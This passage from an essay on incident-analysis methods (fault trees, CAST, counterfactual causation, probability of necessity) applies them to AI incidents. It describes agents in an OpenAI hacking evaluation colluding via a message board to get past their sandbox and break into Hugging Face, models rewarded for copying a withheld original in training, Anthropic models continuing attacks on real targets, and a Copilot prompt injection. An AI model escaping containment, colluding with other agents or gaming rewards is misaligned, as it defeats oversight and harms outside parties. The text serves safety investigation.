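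*The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) does the same with a hospital error in which a patient received someone else's medication. One chain of whys ends at a badly designed wristband printer, another at the hospital's failure to see "non-clinical" equipment as critical to safety, and another at a culture of "just get the job done". A full diagram of the incident has 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors, so a team that settles on one root cause deals with less than 3% of them. Card wrote the chains himself, so they show that the method can lead to different root causes, but not how often real teams disagree.

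Card also rejects the assumption that the deepest cause is the best one to fix. If nurses could not give a medicine without scanning the patient's wristband, a broken printer could no longer lead to this error. A deeper fix is sometimes worth more because it also prevents many other kinds of error, as a better workplace culture would.

### Fault trees

A fault tree lets the analyst record several chains of causes at once. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s to study the launch system of an American nuclear missile. The analyst writes the harm at the top and works downwards, splitting each event into the events that could produce it. An "and" gate means the event above it happens only if all the events below it do, and an "or" gate means any one of them is enough.

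In the shop, a leak happens only if the agent opens the wrong account *and* the filter lets the message through. The agent might open the wrong account because two customers share a name *or* because a customer mistypes an account number. The filter might let the message through because it is off *or* because it misses the problem.

Suppose that shared names cause 10 wrong accounts in every 10,000 conversations and typing errors cause 2. The filter is off 20% of the time, and misses 5% of leaks when it is on. The chance of a leak in any one conversation is then

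0.0012 × (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.0012 × 0.24 = 0.000288.

The analyst can use the same calculation to compare repairs:

| Repair | Leaks per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8 |
| Require an order number, which ends mix-ups over names | 4.8 |
| Keep the filter on | 6.0 |
| Both | 1.0 |

Either repair prevents about 80% of the leaks, so the two analysts would gain little by arguing about which of them found the real root cause.

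The calculation assumes that the failures are independent. If staff switch off the filter at busy times, when customers also make more typing errors, the true risk is higher. The assumption is much less accurate for agents trying to get past safeguards. OpenAI's agents looked for weaknesses and shared what they found, so one discovery could defeat the same safeguard in hundreds of runs. OpenAI concluded that a company needs several overlapping controls that do not depend on each other.

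A fault tree also contains only the failures that somebody thought of. A tree for OpenAI's sandbox, drawn in early May, would probably have had a branch for an agent escaping alone but none for agents helping each other across separate tests.

### Why investigators stop where they do

Investigators often stop at the causes they can do something about. *Utilizing process mining in quality management*, a case study in radiation oncology, makes this a rule, with investigators asking why until the answers reach something outside the team's control, such as the national economy. This is sensible for a team that wants to repair its own work, but it makes the root cause depend on who is investigating. An engineer on call may have to stop at a faulty server, while a board of directors could ask who approved the budget for monitoring it.

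Hospital teams may also stop at "a cause of mutual convenience" and leave out causes that they consider beyond the organisation's remit, according to *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017). *Effectiveness and Efficiency of Root Cause Analysis in Medicine* (Wu, Lipshutz and Pronovost, 2008) describes a team that did this. A nurse had connected a spinal anaesthetic to a tube in a patient's vein, where it could have been lethal. The team found flaws in the equipment's design but thought that fixing them was beyond its scope, so it recommended retraining the staff. A national reporting programme had received 1,600 reports of the same mix-up since 1999.

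Investigators also tend to find the kind of cause they expect. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, uses the phrase "what you look for is what you find", from research on accident investigation. Someone who thinks of an accident as a row of falling dominoes will look for a sequence of events. At an AI company, a security engineer will tend to find a vulnerability, and an alignment researcher a badly trained model. Investigators' recommendations also depend on more than the causes they find. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg et al., 2010) studied these other influences and concluded that they go well beyond the cognitive and political biases people usually mention.

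Richard Cook, an anaesthetist and safety researcher, objected to the idea of a root cause in his 1998 essay *How Complex Systems Fail*. He argued that complex systems always contain several flaws and usually keep working because people and backup systems compensate for them. A serious accident happens only when several flaws combine, so calling one of them the root is arbitrary. Anthropic's incidents fit this description because they combined a misconfigured test environment with models that sometimes explained away the evidence that their targets were real.

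### Does root-cause analysis reduce harm?

By 2008, US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals had done more than 7,000 root-cause analyses, which experts estimate took 20 to 90 hours each. Yet Wu and colleagues found no published study of whether root-cause analysis reduced risk in medicine. The two most common recommendations were to retrain staff and to write a new policy. Wu and colleagues consider both weak, and give redesigning a product or process as an example of a strong action. In the two studies that measured implementation, hospitals had fully carried out only 61% and 68% of the recommendations.

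Peerally and colleagues describe a real case in which the analysis did not prevent a repeat. A surgeon at a large hospital put the wrong lens into a patient's eye. Investigators found that two lenses had been in the operating room, one brought in by an assistant, and that staff had not double-checked properly. The hospital made surgeons responsible for choosing the lens, trained its staff and put up a poster. A year later another patient there received the wrong lens, this time chosen by the surgeon. The main fix had moved the task to somebody who could make the same mistake. Still, one repeat is weak evidence about the fix, because such errors could have become rarer without disappearing.

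The critics disagree about the remedy. Card wants hospitals to stop using the five whys in investigations. Peerally and colleagues would keep root-cause analysis, but want trained investigators, analysis of many incidents together, and checks on whether the fixes work. Wu and colleagues would add to every analysis the question of whether the risk of a repeat has fallen.

Defenders of root cause analysis (RCA) answered that hospitals should do it better. Patient Safety Solutions' *Trolling the RCA* (2017), a reply to several critical articles, declared, "The RCA is not dead." The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *RCA2*, a reformed version, has hospitals choose cases by risk, include near misses and measure whether their actions work. The defenders have a good point, since many complaints are about poor practice. RCA also seems to have helped somewhat at Veterans Affairs, where reviewers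 who adopted it blamed individuals less and found more problems with communication and procedures. Most health systems still require RCA, according to *Hospital managers’ experiences of conducting a root cause analysis* (2025), which also cites a study that found most of the proposed fixes weak.

In 2022 England's National Health Service introduced the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which replaced a system that had called for a root-cause analysis after every serious incident. Hospitals now plan which kinds of incident to investigate in depth and can use shorter team reviews for others. The in-depth investigations look at how equipment, tasks, staffing and organisation interact. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) recommends the five whys only for a "very superficial review of a simple problem". Wu and colleagues' demand for evidence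 also applies to whether patients are safer under the new framework.

Readers of AI postmortems can sort promised fixes the same way. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI removed the package server from its research environment, which is a strong action because it works even if everyone forgets about it. Telling staff to escalate alerts sooner would be a weak action.

### CAST, step by step

Card names several alternatives to the five whys, including Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory, or CAST. Its inventor is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, treats safety as a problem of control. On this view, accidents happen when the people, rules and machines that should keep a process within safe limits fail to do so. An investigator therefore asks why the controls were inadequate, and does not look for the event that started it all. The work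 has five steps, applied here to the Hugging Face case:

1. **Define the loss and the hazard.** The loss was unauthorised access to another company's systems. The hazard, meaning the dangerous state that made the loss possible, was that agents in a hacking test could reach the internet. The safety rule that should have held was that agents stay inside the test environment.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of who or what controls what, and how information comes back. Executives set budgets and priorities, evaluation staff choose tasks and settings, responders can stop a run, and the sandbox limits the agents. Alerts, transcripts and staff reports carry information back up.
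3. **Examine each part.** Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list four things to identify for each part of the structure: its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the context that explains them, and any flaws in its "mental (process) model", meaning its picture of what was going on.
4. **Examine the structure as a whole.** The investigator looks for poor coordination, missing feedback and changes that weakened the controls over time.
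5. **Recommend changes.** Each change needs someone responsible for it and a later check on whether it worked.

Outsiders can fill in only part of the third step. In this table the last column is mostly inference:

| Who | Safety responsibility | Action that contributed | Context | Possible mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff | Choose tasks and settings that are safe to run | Ran very hard tasks with some safeguards off | They wanted to measure the models' full ability | An agent that cannot solve a task will simply fail |
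| On-call staff, June 27 | Decide whether an alert requires a stop | Advised that the run could continue | Unpublished | The traffic was normal for a hacking test |
| Leaders of the response, early July | Make the environment safe again | Repaired known weaknesses without dealing with the agents' communication | They did not know how important the message board was | The problem was a vulnerable server |
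| Executives | Provide enough monitoring | Reportedly added no security measures after two employees' warning | They wanted to release models on time | The existing monitoring was good enough |

All four rows describe causes, and none of them is the root. Each also suggests a different repair.

For the fourth step, *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) explains the coordination problem well. An evaluation researcher could see a model behaving oddly in one task, a security system could detect suspicious network traffic, and the people who ran the servers could see a service failing. Each picked up part of the same activity and classed it as a different kind of problem. Singh also draws on Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which engineers and managers repeatedly judged technical problems manageable, until each decision to proceed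 helped justify the next. Similarly, repairing a server can come to seem reason enough to restart a test. Singh recommends giving a safety team the power to refuse a restart and keeping a written record of the reasons for every restart.

CAST takes a lot of work and requires access to managers as well as logs. The investigator still has to choose where to stop, such as whether the diagram ends with the company's executives or includes its investors and regulators. A long list of contributing factors can also make everyone seem only slightly responsible, which may suit a company under investigation. Showing that CAST reduces accidents is as hard as showing that root-cause analysis does.

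### Frameworks for AI incidents

Ezell and colleagues adapt methods from the study of human error to AI agents and sort causes into three groups. System factors are properties that an agent brings to every task, such as its training data, the developer's standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors are specific to a situation, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a web page with malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are failures to notice or understand something, or to make a good decision or carry it out. Ezell and colleagues use these terms only to classify behaviour and do not assume that agents think as people do.

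An investigator needs training records and change logs to identify system factors, inputs and tool records to identify contextual factors, and the model's reasoning and actions to identify cognitive errors. In 2025, researchers discovered that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Microsoft's software had not filtered out the malicious email or blocked the response. They did not have the evidence to tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for its user's or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. These errors probably need different fixes, so Microsoft's repair is hard to judge from outside.

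One important system factor at OpenAI was that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the setup, obtained the original and copied it, and training rewarded the result. The unsolved tasks and the shared package server were contextual factors.

Managers' decisions don't clearly fit any of the three groups. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a precedent has separate levels for unsafe supervision and organisational influences. An investigator who used only their three groups could describe the Hugging Face incident in detail without asking who let the tests resume.

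Language models can help draft the analysis. Sidhu and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which Simon Mylius used language models to infer possible causes from AI incident reports and arrange them in fault trees. This method can find branches that a human analyst has overlooked, with little effort. But a model given only a short incident report will fill the gaps with the usual causes of such incidents, and the result can look as convincing as a branch supported by evidence. An investigator should therefore attach a log, document or interview to each branch and mark the others as guesses. Drafting the tree several times with different models would also show how much it depends on arbitrary choices.

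Better methods won't help much if the reports contain too little information. Sidhu and colleagues found no agreement on whether an incident report should contain enough to establish causes or should only identify cases that deserve an investigation. Under the European Commission's template, the initial report covers little more than what went wrong and the likely cause, and root causes are left for the final report. The OECD's framework covers more from the start, with categories such as human error, misuse and overreliance on AI. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open-ended questions without guidance may produce uninformative answers. They also note that the memory systems of AI agents may not keep enough information for an investigator to trace what happened, especially when several agents interact.

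Comparing incidents is difficult too. The AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to all of its cases, so an investigator cannot simply look up how often impossible tasks lead agents to break rules.

### Did unsolved tasks cause the agents to cooperate?

The 198 ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved supplied 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The other 700 supplied the remaining 7%. Dividing each share by the number of tasks in its group makes them comparable:

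(93% / 198) / (7% / 700) = 0.470% / 0.010% ≈ 47.

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as any other task. This ratio does not depend on how many tasks the agents discussed. If they discussed 100, for example, 93 of the 198 unsolved tasks came up (47%), but only 7 of the other 700 (1%). OpenAI rounded its figure to a whole percentage, so the exact ratio could be from about 44 to 51.

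A ratio this large is hard to dismiss as chance, and other evidence suggests that being stuck made agents cooperate. On May 8, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get to the internet through the package server, leaving a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking other agents to upload a file it was missing. OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to join the board as their tasks got harder and their reasoning got longer.

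The ratio does not prove that unsolved tasks were the cause. Agents with unsolved tasks probably worked for longer, which gave them more time to find the board. If the extra time was the cause, a long but solvable task would have been just as risky, and a time limit might have helped as much as removing the unsolved tasks. OpenAI's report also omits how many agents worked on each task. If twice as many worked on each unsolved task, the ratio per agent would be only about half as large. The figure also counts the tasks that agents discussed, not the agents who joined. An agent with an easy task could have joined the board and discussed someone else's hard one.

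Causation could also run the other way, since some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. But this can explain very little of the ratio, because OpenAI counted a task as unsolved only if no model had ever solved it, despite many attempts.

To separate these explanations, researchers could give agents solvable and unsolvable versions of the same task, with the same time limit, and count how many look for other agents in each version. They would have to run the experiment in an environment much better sealed than the original.

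Even if the experiment confirmed the cause, the unsolved tasks would not be *the* root cause. If agents had discussed them no more often than the others, about 91% fewer tasks would have been discussed, by the same arithmetic. The remaining 9% might still have been enough, because one agent that finds a way out can tell all the others. Several factors can also each pass the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without a given factor. For instance, in a properly sealed environment, the same tasks would have led only to failed attempts.

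### The dispute over "rogue agents"

People who call the agents "rogue" treat the models as the cause of the incident. Singh objects that this obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. Nguyen and colleagues go further and describe the incident as a conventional failure of safeguards. They list the company's decisions over 64 days, from the May 26 observation to July 29, when OpenAI found and shut down one last version of the research model. They see no evidence that the agents could not be controlled.

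OpenAI's own explanation gives them some support. Its chapter on alignment describes a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" made up of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages that led agents away from their goals. OpenAI staff chose those tasks and trained those models, but the list does not include any decision to continue or restart a test. OpenAI reports these decisions elsewhere in the document, but a reader who turned to the list for an explanation would learn much more about the models than about the managers.

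Nguyen and colleagues' timeline is also flawed. They call the signs in May "ignored" and the June 27 alert "overridden", although staff did investigate that alert. Their June 27 entry also mentions roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. Those figures come from METR, which used almost no data from before July 7, so the responders in June probably saw something much smaller. Listing the later figures under June 27 makes the advice look worse than the evidence supports.

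They also argue that a model's outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". People did build and train the models, but that doesn't explain why models behave differently in similar conditions. In Anthropic's incidents, one model stopped its attack on a real target, while another recognised a real company and carried on. An investigator who looked only at management would miss that difference, and might leave in place a training process that rewards cheating. The managers and procedures that let the tests resume would also stay in place if the investigation covered only the models.

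Singh's position is easier to defend. He accepts that the agents had real freedom to choose how to pursue their tasks, which he and a co-author call "delegated discretion". He also accepts that agents may use this freedom in ways nobody anticipated, but he says the company that gives it to them is still responsible for limiting it. An investigator who takes this view can explain the attack partly by the models' training and still hold managers responsible for the weak limits.

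The managers' part of the explanation may even be easier to establish, because emails and approval records could show who approved the restart on July 7 and why, without anyone having to work out what an agent believed.

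## What it means to say a safeguard would have prevented the harm

An investigator has to infer whether refusing to restart OpenAI's evaluations on July 7 would have kept the agents out of Hugging Face, because emails and approval records only document what happened. Philosophers, accident investigators and statisticians have each found ways to make claims about what would have happened precise enough to debate.

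### The but-for test and the nearest world

Courts often ask whether a harm would have happened "but for" something the defendant did. Under this test, as *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) states it, A is a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. A prevention claim applies the same test to a missing safeguard. If a break-in would not have happened with a monitor running, the lack of a monitor was a cause of the break-in. People treat an absence as a cause in the same way when they blame a gardener for not watering plants that died.

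Nobody can observe the world in which the monitor was running, so we need an account of what would make a claim about that world true. The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Lewis compared possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have gone, by how closely they resemble the actual one. "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true if some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but without C. So the monitor would have prevented the break-in if no break-in happens in the nearest world where the monitor was running.

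On Lewis's standard reading, the past stays as it was until just before the change. The writer of a postmortem therefore has to imagine the monitor at the company as it was, with the same sandbox and the same people on call that weekend. Lewis excluded "backtracking", which here would mean reasoning that a company with a good monitor would have been more careful, and so would also have sealed its sandbox and trained its staff better. Almost any safeguard looks good if the writer assumes these other improvements too.

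The writer also has to specify the safeguard. "Better monitoring would have prevented this" could refer to many different monitors. If the company had added one, it would probably have been the mediocre monitor it already used elsewhere, rather than the best one anybody could build. The writer has to specify the harm and its time frame too. A safeguard that delayed the agents by three days would have prevented "a break-in at Hugging Face on July 11", but perhaps not "a break-in at an outside company in July".

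### Why-Because Analysis

Peter Ladkin and his colleagues at Bielefeld University use Lewis's idea in Why-Because Analysis, a method for investigating accidents. Their research group, RVS, applies it mainly to air, rail and sea accidents. Investigators have also used it for computer security failures.

The investigator draws a graph with the accident at one end and works backwards, adding arrows from causes to effects. Each arrow has to pass the Counterfactual Test, in which, as Sanders words it in *Why-Because Analysis*, the investigator asks whether the effect could have occurred if the factor had not. If it could not, the factor is a "necessary causal factor". The investigator then applies the Causal Sufficiency Test, checking whether each effect had to happen once all its listed causes were present. If it didn't, the graph is missing at least one cause.

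Sanders illustrates the method with a rail accident at Glenbrook, near Sydney. On December 2, 1999, a commuter train ran into the back of a long-distance train, the Indian Pacific, which had been waiting at a signal and was just moving off (Ladkin, 2005, *Why-Because Analysis of the Glenbrook, NSW Rail Accident*). Sanders's graph has 13 factors besides the collision, including a failed signal, a failed telephone and a signaller who believed the track was clear and let the commuter train enter.

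The signaller's permission passes the Counterfactual Test if the second train would have stayed out without it. But the permission alone did not make a collision certain, because the Indian Pacific also had to still be there and the second driver had to be going too fast to stop in time. A list of causes containing only the signaller's mistake would therefore fail the Causal Sufficiency Test, and the investigator would have to keep looking. In *Formalism Helps in Describing Accidents*, Ladkin and Loer used a simple formal notation to check the official report's "probable cause" for a 1979 airliner crash in Chicago and found that it omitted something stated in the body of the report.

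The Counterfactual Test is strict, because a factor fails if the accident *could* still have happened without it. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau asks only whether the accident would "probably" not have happened, which it defines as a chance of more than 66%. Its investigators used to apply a stricter standard, so they mostly listed technical faults and pilots' actions and rarely named problems in the organisation. The looser test lets them say more about managers, but with less certainty.

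After a fatal crash near Lockhart River in 2005, Australia's aviation regulator told the inquest that the 66% threshold was too low. The coroner praised the investigation overall but doubted that anyone could measure the causes of human behaviour so precisely. Both objections apply to AI incidents, where investigators will seldom be certain what an on-call engineer would have done. A rough probability is still better than an unqualified "would have", provided the writer explains how they arrived at it.

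### Where the but-for test fails

The test can identify causes that don't help improve safety. ATSB gives the example of a train driver who arrives ten minutes late for work, so the train leaves late and hits a bus at a level crossing. The collision would not have happened if the driver had been on time, but punctuality does not make level crossings safer. ATSB therefore counts only factors that increase risk in general.

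A more serious problem is that the test can miss causes when either of two would have been enough to produce the harm. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations* (2005), imagine two arsonists who drop matches in a dry forest, where either match would burn it down. Removing just one match would not have saved the forest, so by the but-for test neither match caused the fire. Something similar could happen if two of a company's agents leaked the same customer list on the same night, one by email and one through a file-sharing site. If the company had no filter on either channel, an investigator who considers one missing filter at a time will conclude that neither omission mattered.

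The test also fails when a backup cause would have taken over. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and breaks it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have broken even without her throw, but she clearly broke it. Likewise, an agent might break into a system with a stolen password while a second agent waits to use another if the first attempt fails. Without the first password, the break-in would still have happened a few minutes later.

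Halpern and Pearl handle such cases with a definition of "actual causation", which means the causation of one particular event. They describe a situation as a set of variables, with equations that state how each depends on the others, and then apply the but-for test while holding some of the variables fixed. In Halpern's version of 2015, which is the simplest, X is an actual cause of Y if it meets three conditions:

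1. X and Y both happened.
2. For some set of other variables, possibly empty, Y would not have happened if X had been different and those variables had kept the values they actually had.
3. X includes nothing superfluous. Dropping a match and sneezing did not cause the fire if dropping the match was enough.

To apply this to the bottle, the analyst includes a variable for whether Billy's rock hits it, which it did not. If the analyst holds that fact fixed, the bottle would survive without Suzy's throw, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause, because nothing the analyst can hold fixed would make the bottle's breaking depend on it.

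With the arsonists, neither match passes the test alone, because the other would still have burned the forest. Changing both would have saved the forest, so the two matches together are the cause and each is part of it. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition made each match a cause by itself, because it also allowed the analyst to set other variables to values they never had. The later definition is more useful for the leaked customer list, because it correctly implies that the company needed both filters.

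Removing an actual cause of a harm would not always have prevented it. The first agent's stolen password was an actual cause of the break-in, because the analyst may hold fixed the fact that the second agent did not break in. But if the company had cancelled that password, the second agent would have broken in. The plain but-for test therefore gives the right answer for prevention claims. A postmortem can correctly identify what caused a harm and still recommend a fix that would not have prevented it.

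Even when a safeguard was in place and no harm occurred, the safeguard may not have prevented it. In one of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison someone's coffee, a bodyguard puts an antidote in it, and the intended victim survives. The 2005 definition counts the antidote as a cause of the survival, while the 2015 definition counts it only as part of a cause. Most people would give the bodyguard no credit, and a company should not claim that its filter prevented a theft if the agent had already given up.

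In another version, the assassin adds the poison only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. Halpern admits that the bodyguard then gets credit under every version of the definition, used by itself. The same problem could arise at an AI company if its staff ran a dangerous test only because they trusted a monitor. If the monitor caught an agent, the company could report that the monitor prevented a break-in, even though nobody would have run the test without it.

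The verdict also depends on which variables the analyst includes. A fire needs oxygen, but oxygen cannot count as a cause if the analyst treats it as part of the background. Similarly, an analyst who models OpenAI's servers, agents and alerts but takes the July 7 restart as given cannot find that the restart caused anything. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) accepts that this makes such judgements partly subjective. Halpern and Pearl think the debate should be about which model is better. According to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021), their definitions of causation are by far the most influential, although dozens of papers have tried to improve on them.

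### The probability of necessity

AI agents given the same task behave differently from run to run, so an investigator can usually give only a probability that a safeguard would have worked. Lewis allowed for chance by asking whether the effect would have been much less likely without its cause. Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), define a more exact quantity, the probability of necessity. For a missing safeguard it is

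PN = P(no harm if the safeguard had been present | the safeguard was absent and harm occurred).

The condition after the bar narrows the claim from all runs to those like the incident, in which the safeguard was missing and the harm happened. The probability is the share of those runs in which the safeguard would have prevented the harm.

No ordinary experiment can measure PN directly, because each run takes place either with the safeguard or without it. But Tian and Pearl proved that the rates of harm put limits on it. If *a* is the rate without the safeguard and *b* is the lower rate with it, then

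(a − b) / a ≤ PN ≤ min(a, 1 − b) / a.

Suppose harm occurs in 40 of 50 runs of a task without a safeguard and in 10 of 50 runs with it. Resampling can supply counts like these. The rate of harm is then 0.8 without the safeguard (*a*) and 0.2 with it (*b*). The probability that the safeguard's absence was necessary for the harm is therefore at least (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75 and at most (1 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 1.

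To see why there is a range, suppose the company could do the same 50 runs with and without the safeguard. Harm occurs in 40 of them without it and in 10 with it. If those 10 are all among the 40, the safeguard prevents harm in 30 of the 40, or 75%. If the 10 are instead the runs that were harmless without the safeguard, it prevents harm in all 40, or 100%, but causes harm in the other 10.

A safeguard can cause harm if, for example, blocking a harmless shortcut leads an agent to try a dangerous one. If the company can rule out such harm, the probability of necessity (PN) is exactly 0.75. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity, and *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) warns that it may not hold in practice.

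The limits also depend on an assumption called exogeneity, or "no confounding", which is that whether the safeguard was on is unrelated to how risky the run was otherwise. Choosing at random which runs get the safeguard satisfies this assumption, but a company's past records usually do not. If staff switch safeguards off for the hardest tests, runs without safeguards will go wrong more often partly because the tests are harder, and the safeguard will look more effective than it is.

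With only fifty runs of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the lower limit on the probability of necessity (PN) is wide, from about 0.56 to 0.86. The company could still fairly say that the safeguard would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Courts have often used a similar rule, holding a defendant responsible if exposure to something more than doubled the risk of an injury, because PN is then above one half. A safeguard that cuts harm by less than half might still have prevented the harm in a particular case, since the formula gives only a minimum for PN.

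Tian and Pearl show how misleading an average can be about a single case. In their invented example, a man dies after choosing to take a drug, and his family sues the manufacturer. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients who received the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who did not receive it. By calculating (16 − 14) / 16, the manufacturer could argue that the drug caused only about one in eight of the deaths among patients who received it.

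But we also have records of 2,000 patients who decided for themselves whether to take the drug. Of the 1,000 who took it, 2 died, and of the 1,000 who did not, 28 died. The trial implies that about 28 of the 2,000 would have died if none had taken the drug. The 28 deaths among people who did not take it already account for that total, so both of the users who died would have lived without the drug. Its probability of necessity is therefore 100%. The trial data did not show that terminally ill patients avoided the drug.

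A safeguard's average success rate may not apply to a particular AI incident, because the run that caused the harm was not a random one. A monitor that stops three quarters of harmful runs in an experiment might have had little chance of stopping the unusually persistent agent behind the real incident. Knowing more about how a safeguard works can narrow the estimated probability that it would have prevented the harm. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes a way to get tighter limits on such probabilities from incomplete knowledge of the causes.

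### A chain of four links

A company often can't test a whole safeguard at once, but it can divide the prevention claim into steps. For a monitor to have prevented a harm, it had to be running, it had to flag the dangerous act, someone had to act on the flag in time, and the agent must have had no other route to the same harm. With invented probabilities, the calculation is:

| Link | Probability, given the links above it | Probability that all links so far hold |
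|---|---|---|
| The monitor was running | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| It flagged the act | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Someone acted in time | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| No other route led to the harm | 0.80 | 0.48 |

Multiplying the probabilities of the links gives 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the monitor would have prevented the harm slightly less than half the time. Each link is above ATSB's threshold of 66%, so a writer who checked the links one by one could call every step "likely" without noticing that the combined probability is below that threshold.

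Each probability applies only if the earlier links held. The 0.7 is the chance that someone intervenes in time once a running monitor has flagged the act. Suppose a company instead finds that its staff stopped 63% of dangerous acts while the monitor was running. That figure already accounts for the acts the monitor missed, because 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Multiplying it by 0.9 again would count those misses twice.

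The probabilities also have to fit the act in question. An unusual attack that is hard for a monitor to recognise is probably hard for staff too. If the monitor flags only half of such attacks and staff act in time on 40% of those flags, the result drops from 0.48 to 0.15. A company that measures each link on easy cases will greatly overestimate the result.

For an agent that tries only once, the human response is the least reliable step in this example. Replacing it with an automatic block that always worked in time would raise the 0.7 to 1 and the overall result to 0.68. The human response was also the step that failed at OpenAI on June 27.

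The last link matters most when an agent can try again. Suppose staff block the flagged act but leave the agent running, and each new attempt has a 20% chance of finding another route. The chance that the agent finds no other route is 0.8 after one attempt, 0.33 after five and 0.11 after ten. After ten attempts, the overall chance of preventing the harm is only about 0.06, and it could not exceed 0.11 even if the first three links were perfect. A better monitor would therefore hardly help unless it also led staff to stop the agent.

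OpenAI's repairs in early July followed this pattern, and because its agents shared what they learned, one success could help all of them. The 20% figure is a simplification because real attempts are not independent. An agent may run out of ideas, or it may get better with each failure.

Repeated attempts can also help the defenders, because each one gives the monitor another chance. If the monitor flags 90% of attempts and its misses are independent, it will flag at least one of three attempts 99.9% of the time. The misses are probably not independent, since a monitor that misreads one attempt is likely to misread the next. The extra flags achieve little unless staff respond to one by ending the run, rather than blocking only the flagged act. A prevention claim should therefore specify what staff would have done after the alert.

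### Dekker's objection

Investigators use Sidney Dekker's work on local rationality to understand past decisions. He thinks counterfactuals have no place in explaining an accident. In *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, Dekker (2002) quotes an official report on an airliner that crashed in a windshear. According to the report, the plane could have escaped if the crew had held its nose at 15 degrees, set a particular engine thrust and raised the landing gear on schedule. Dekker objects that this describes a flight that never happened and doesn't explain why the crew flew as they did.

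Sidney Dekker thinks that counterfactuals feed hindsight bias. An investigator who works back from the crash sees a series of points where the crew made the wrong choice, but the crew may not have noticed that they were making a choice. The chapter *They Should Have …* in Dekker's *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* warns against phrases such as "they could have" and "if only they had". The idea has also reached software failure analysis, where the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs lists counterfactual reasoning as one of three common traps.

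Dekker is right about explaining people's behaviour, but a postmortem is also supposed to prevent a repeat, and every recommendation depends on a counterfactual. Anyone who recommends a new monitor believes it would have made this harm, or one like it, less likely. Dekker accepts that counterfactuals may be useful for finding countermeasures.

Accidents are hard to explain without counterfactuals. Dekker describes a crash that an airline and an aviation authority investigated separately, each blaming different factors. He uses the but-for test to argue that both were right, because if any one of the factors had been absent, events would probably have turned out differently. His objection to counterfactuals is best read as a warning about where to use them. A writer can keep them out of the account of what people thought and did, and use them openly when discussing causes and repairs.

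Tian and Pearl explain how a claim about the past can support a decision about the future. "The harm would not have happened with this safeguard" can often become "if we add this safeguard now, it will prevent such harm". This works only if the relevant conditions stay the same, an assumption they consider reasonable for machines and patients but less so for economies. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a new model may find a route that the old one missed. A monitor that would have stopped the agents of July 2026 might not stop newer ones, so a company that recommends a monitor should say which models it is meant for.

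## Testing a prevention claim by replay, resampling and simulation

Investigators have five main ways to test whether a safeguard would have prevented an incident. The tests lower in this table can usually show more about what would have happened, but they also depend more on things investigators have to make up, such as simulated websites. The third column refers to the four links that must all hold for a monitor to prevent harm: the monitor is running, it flags the act, someone acts in time, and the agent has no other route.

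| Test | What investigators do | Links it tests | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Ask people who know the field to judge the records | All four, but weakly | Treating one person's judgement as a measurement |
| Replay | Run the safeguard over the logs | Whether it flagged the act | Assuming that a flag would have ended the incident |
| Resampling | Restart the model many times from one point, with one thing changed | What the agent does next, including other routes | Starting after the model has already gone wrong |
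| Rerunning | Rebuild the environment and start from the beginning | All four, if the copy includes them | Overlooking a difference between the copy and the original |
| Training | Train a model with the suspected cause and one without it | Whether there would have been a harmful act to flag | Confusing what can cause harm with what did |

### Expert opinion

Doctors have reviewed hospital deaths for decades to decide which ones better care would have prevented, so medicine has good evidence on how much experts agree. In 2001 Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published a study of deaths at seven US Veterans Affairs hospitals, subtitled "Preventability is in the eye of the reviewer". Trained internists read the patients' records and judged whether optimal care would have saved them. They rated 22.7% of deaths among patients in active care as at least possibly preventable, and 6% as probably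 or definitely preventable, according to Patient Safety Alert's *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001). Hayward and Hofer also estimated that 0.5% of the patients would have lived another three months with optimal care. A writer could cite any of these figures as the share of deaths that were "preventable", though the highest is about 45 times the lowest.

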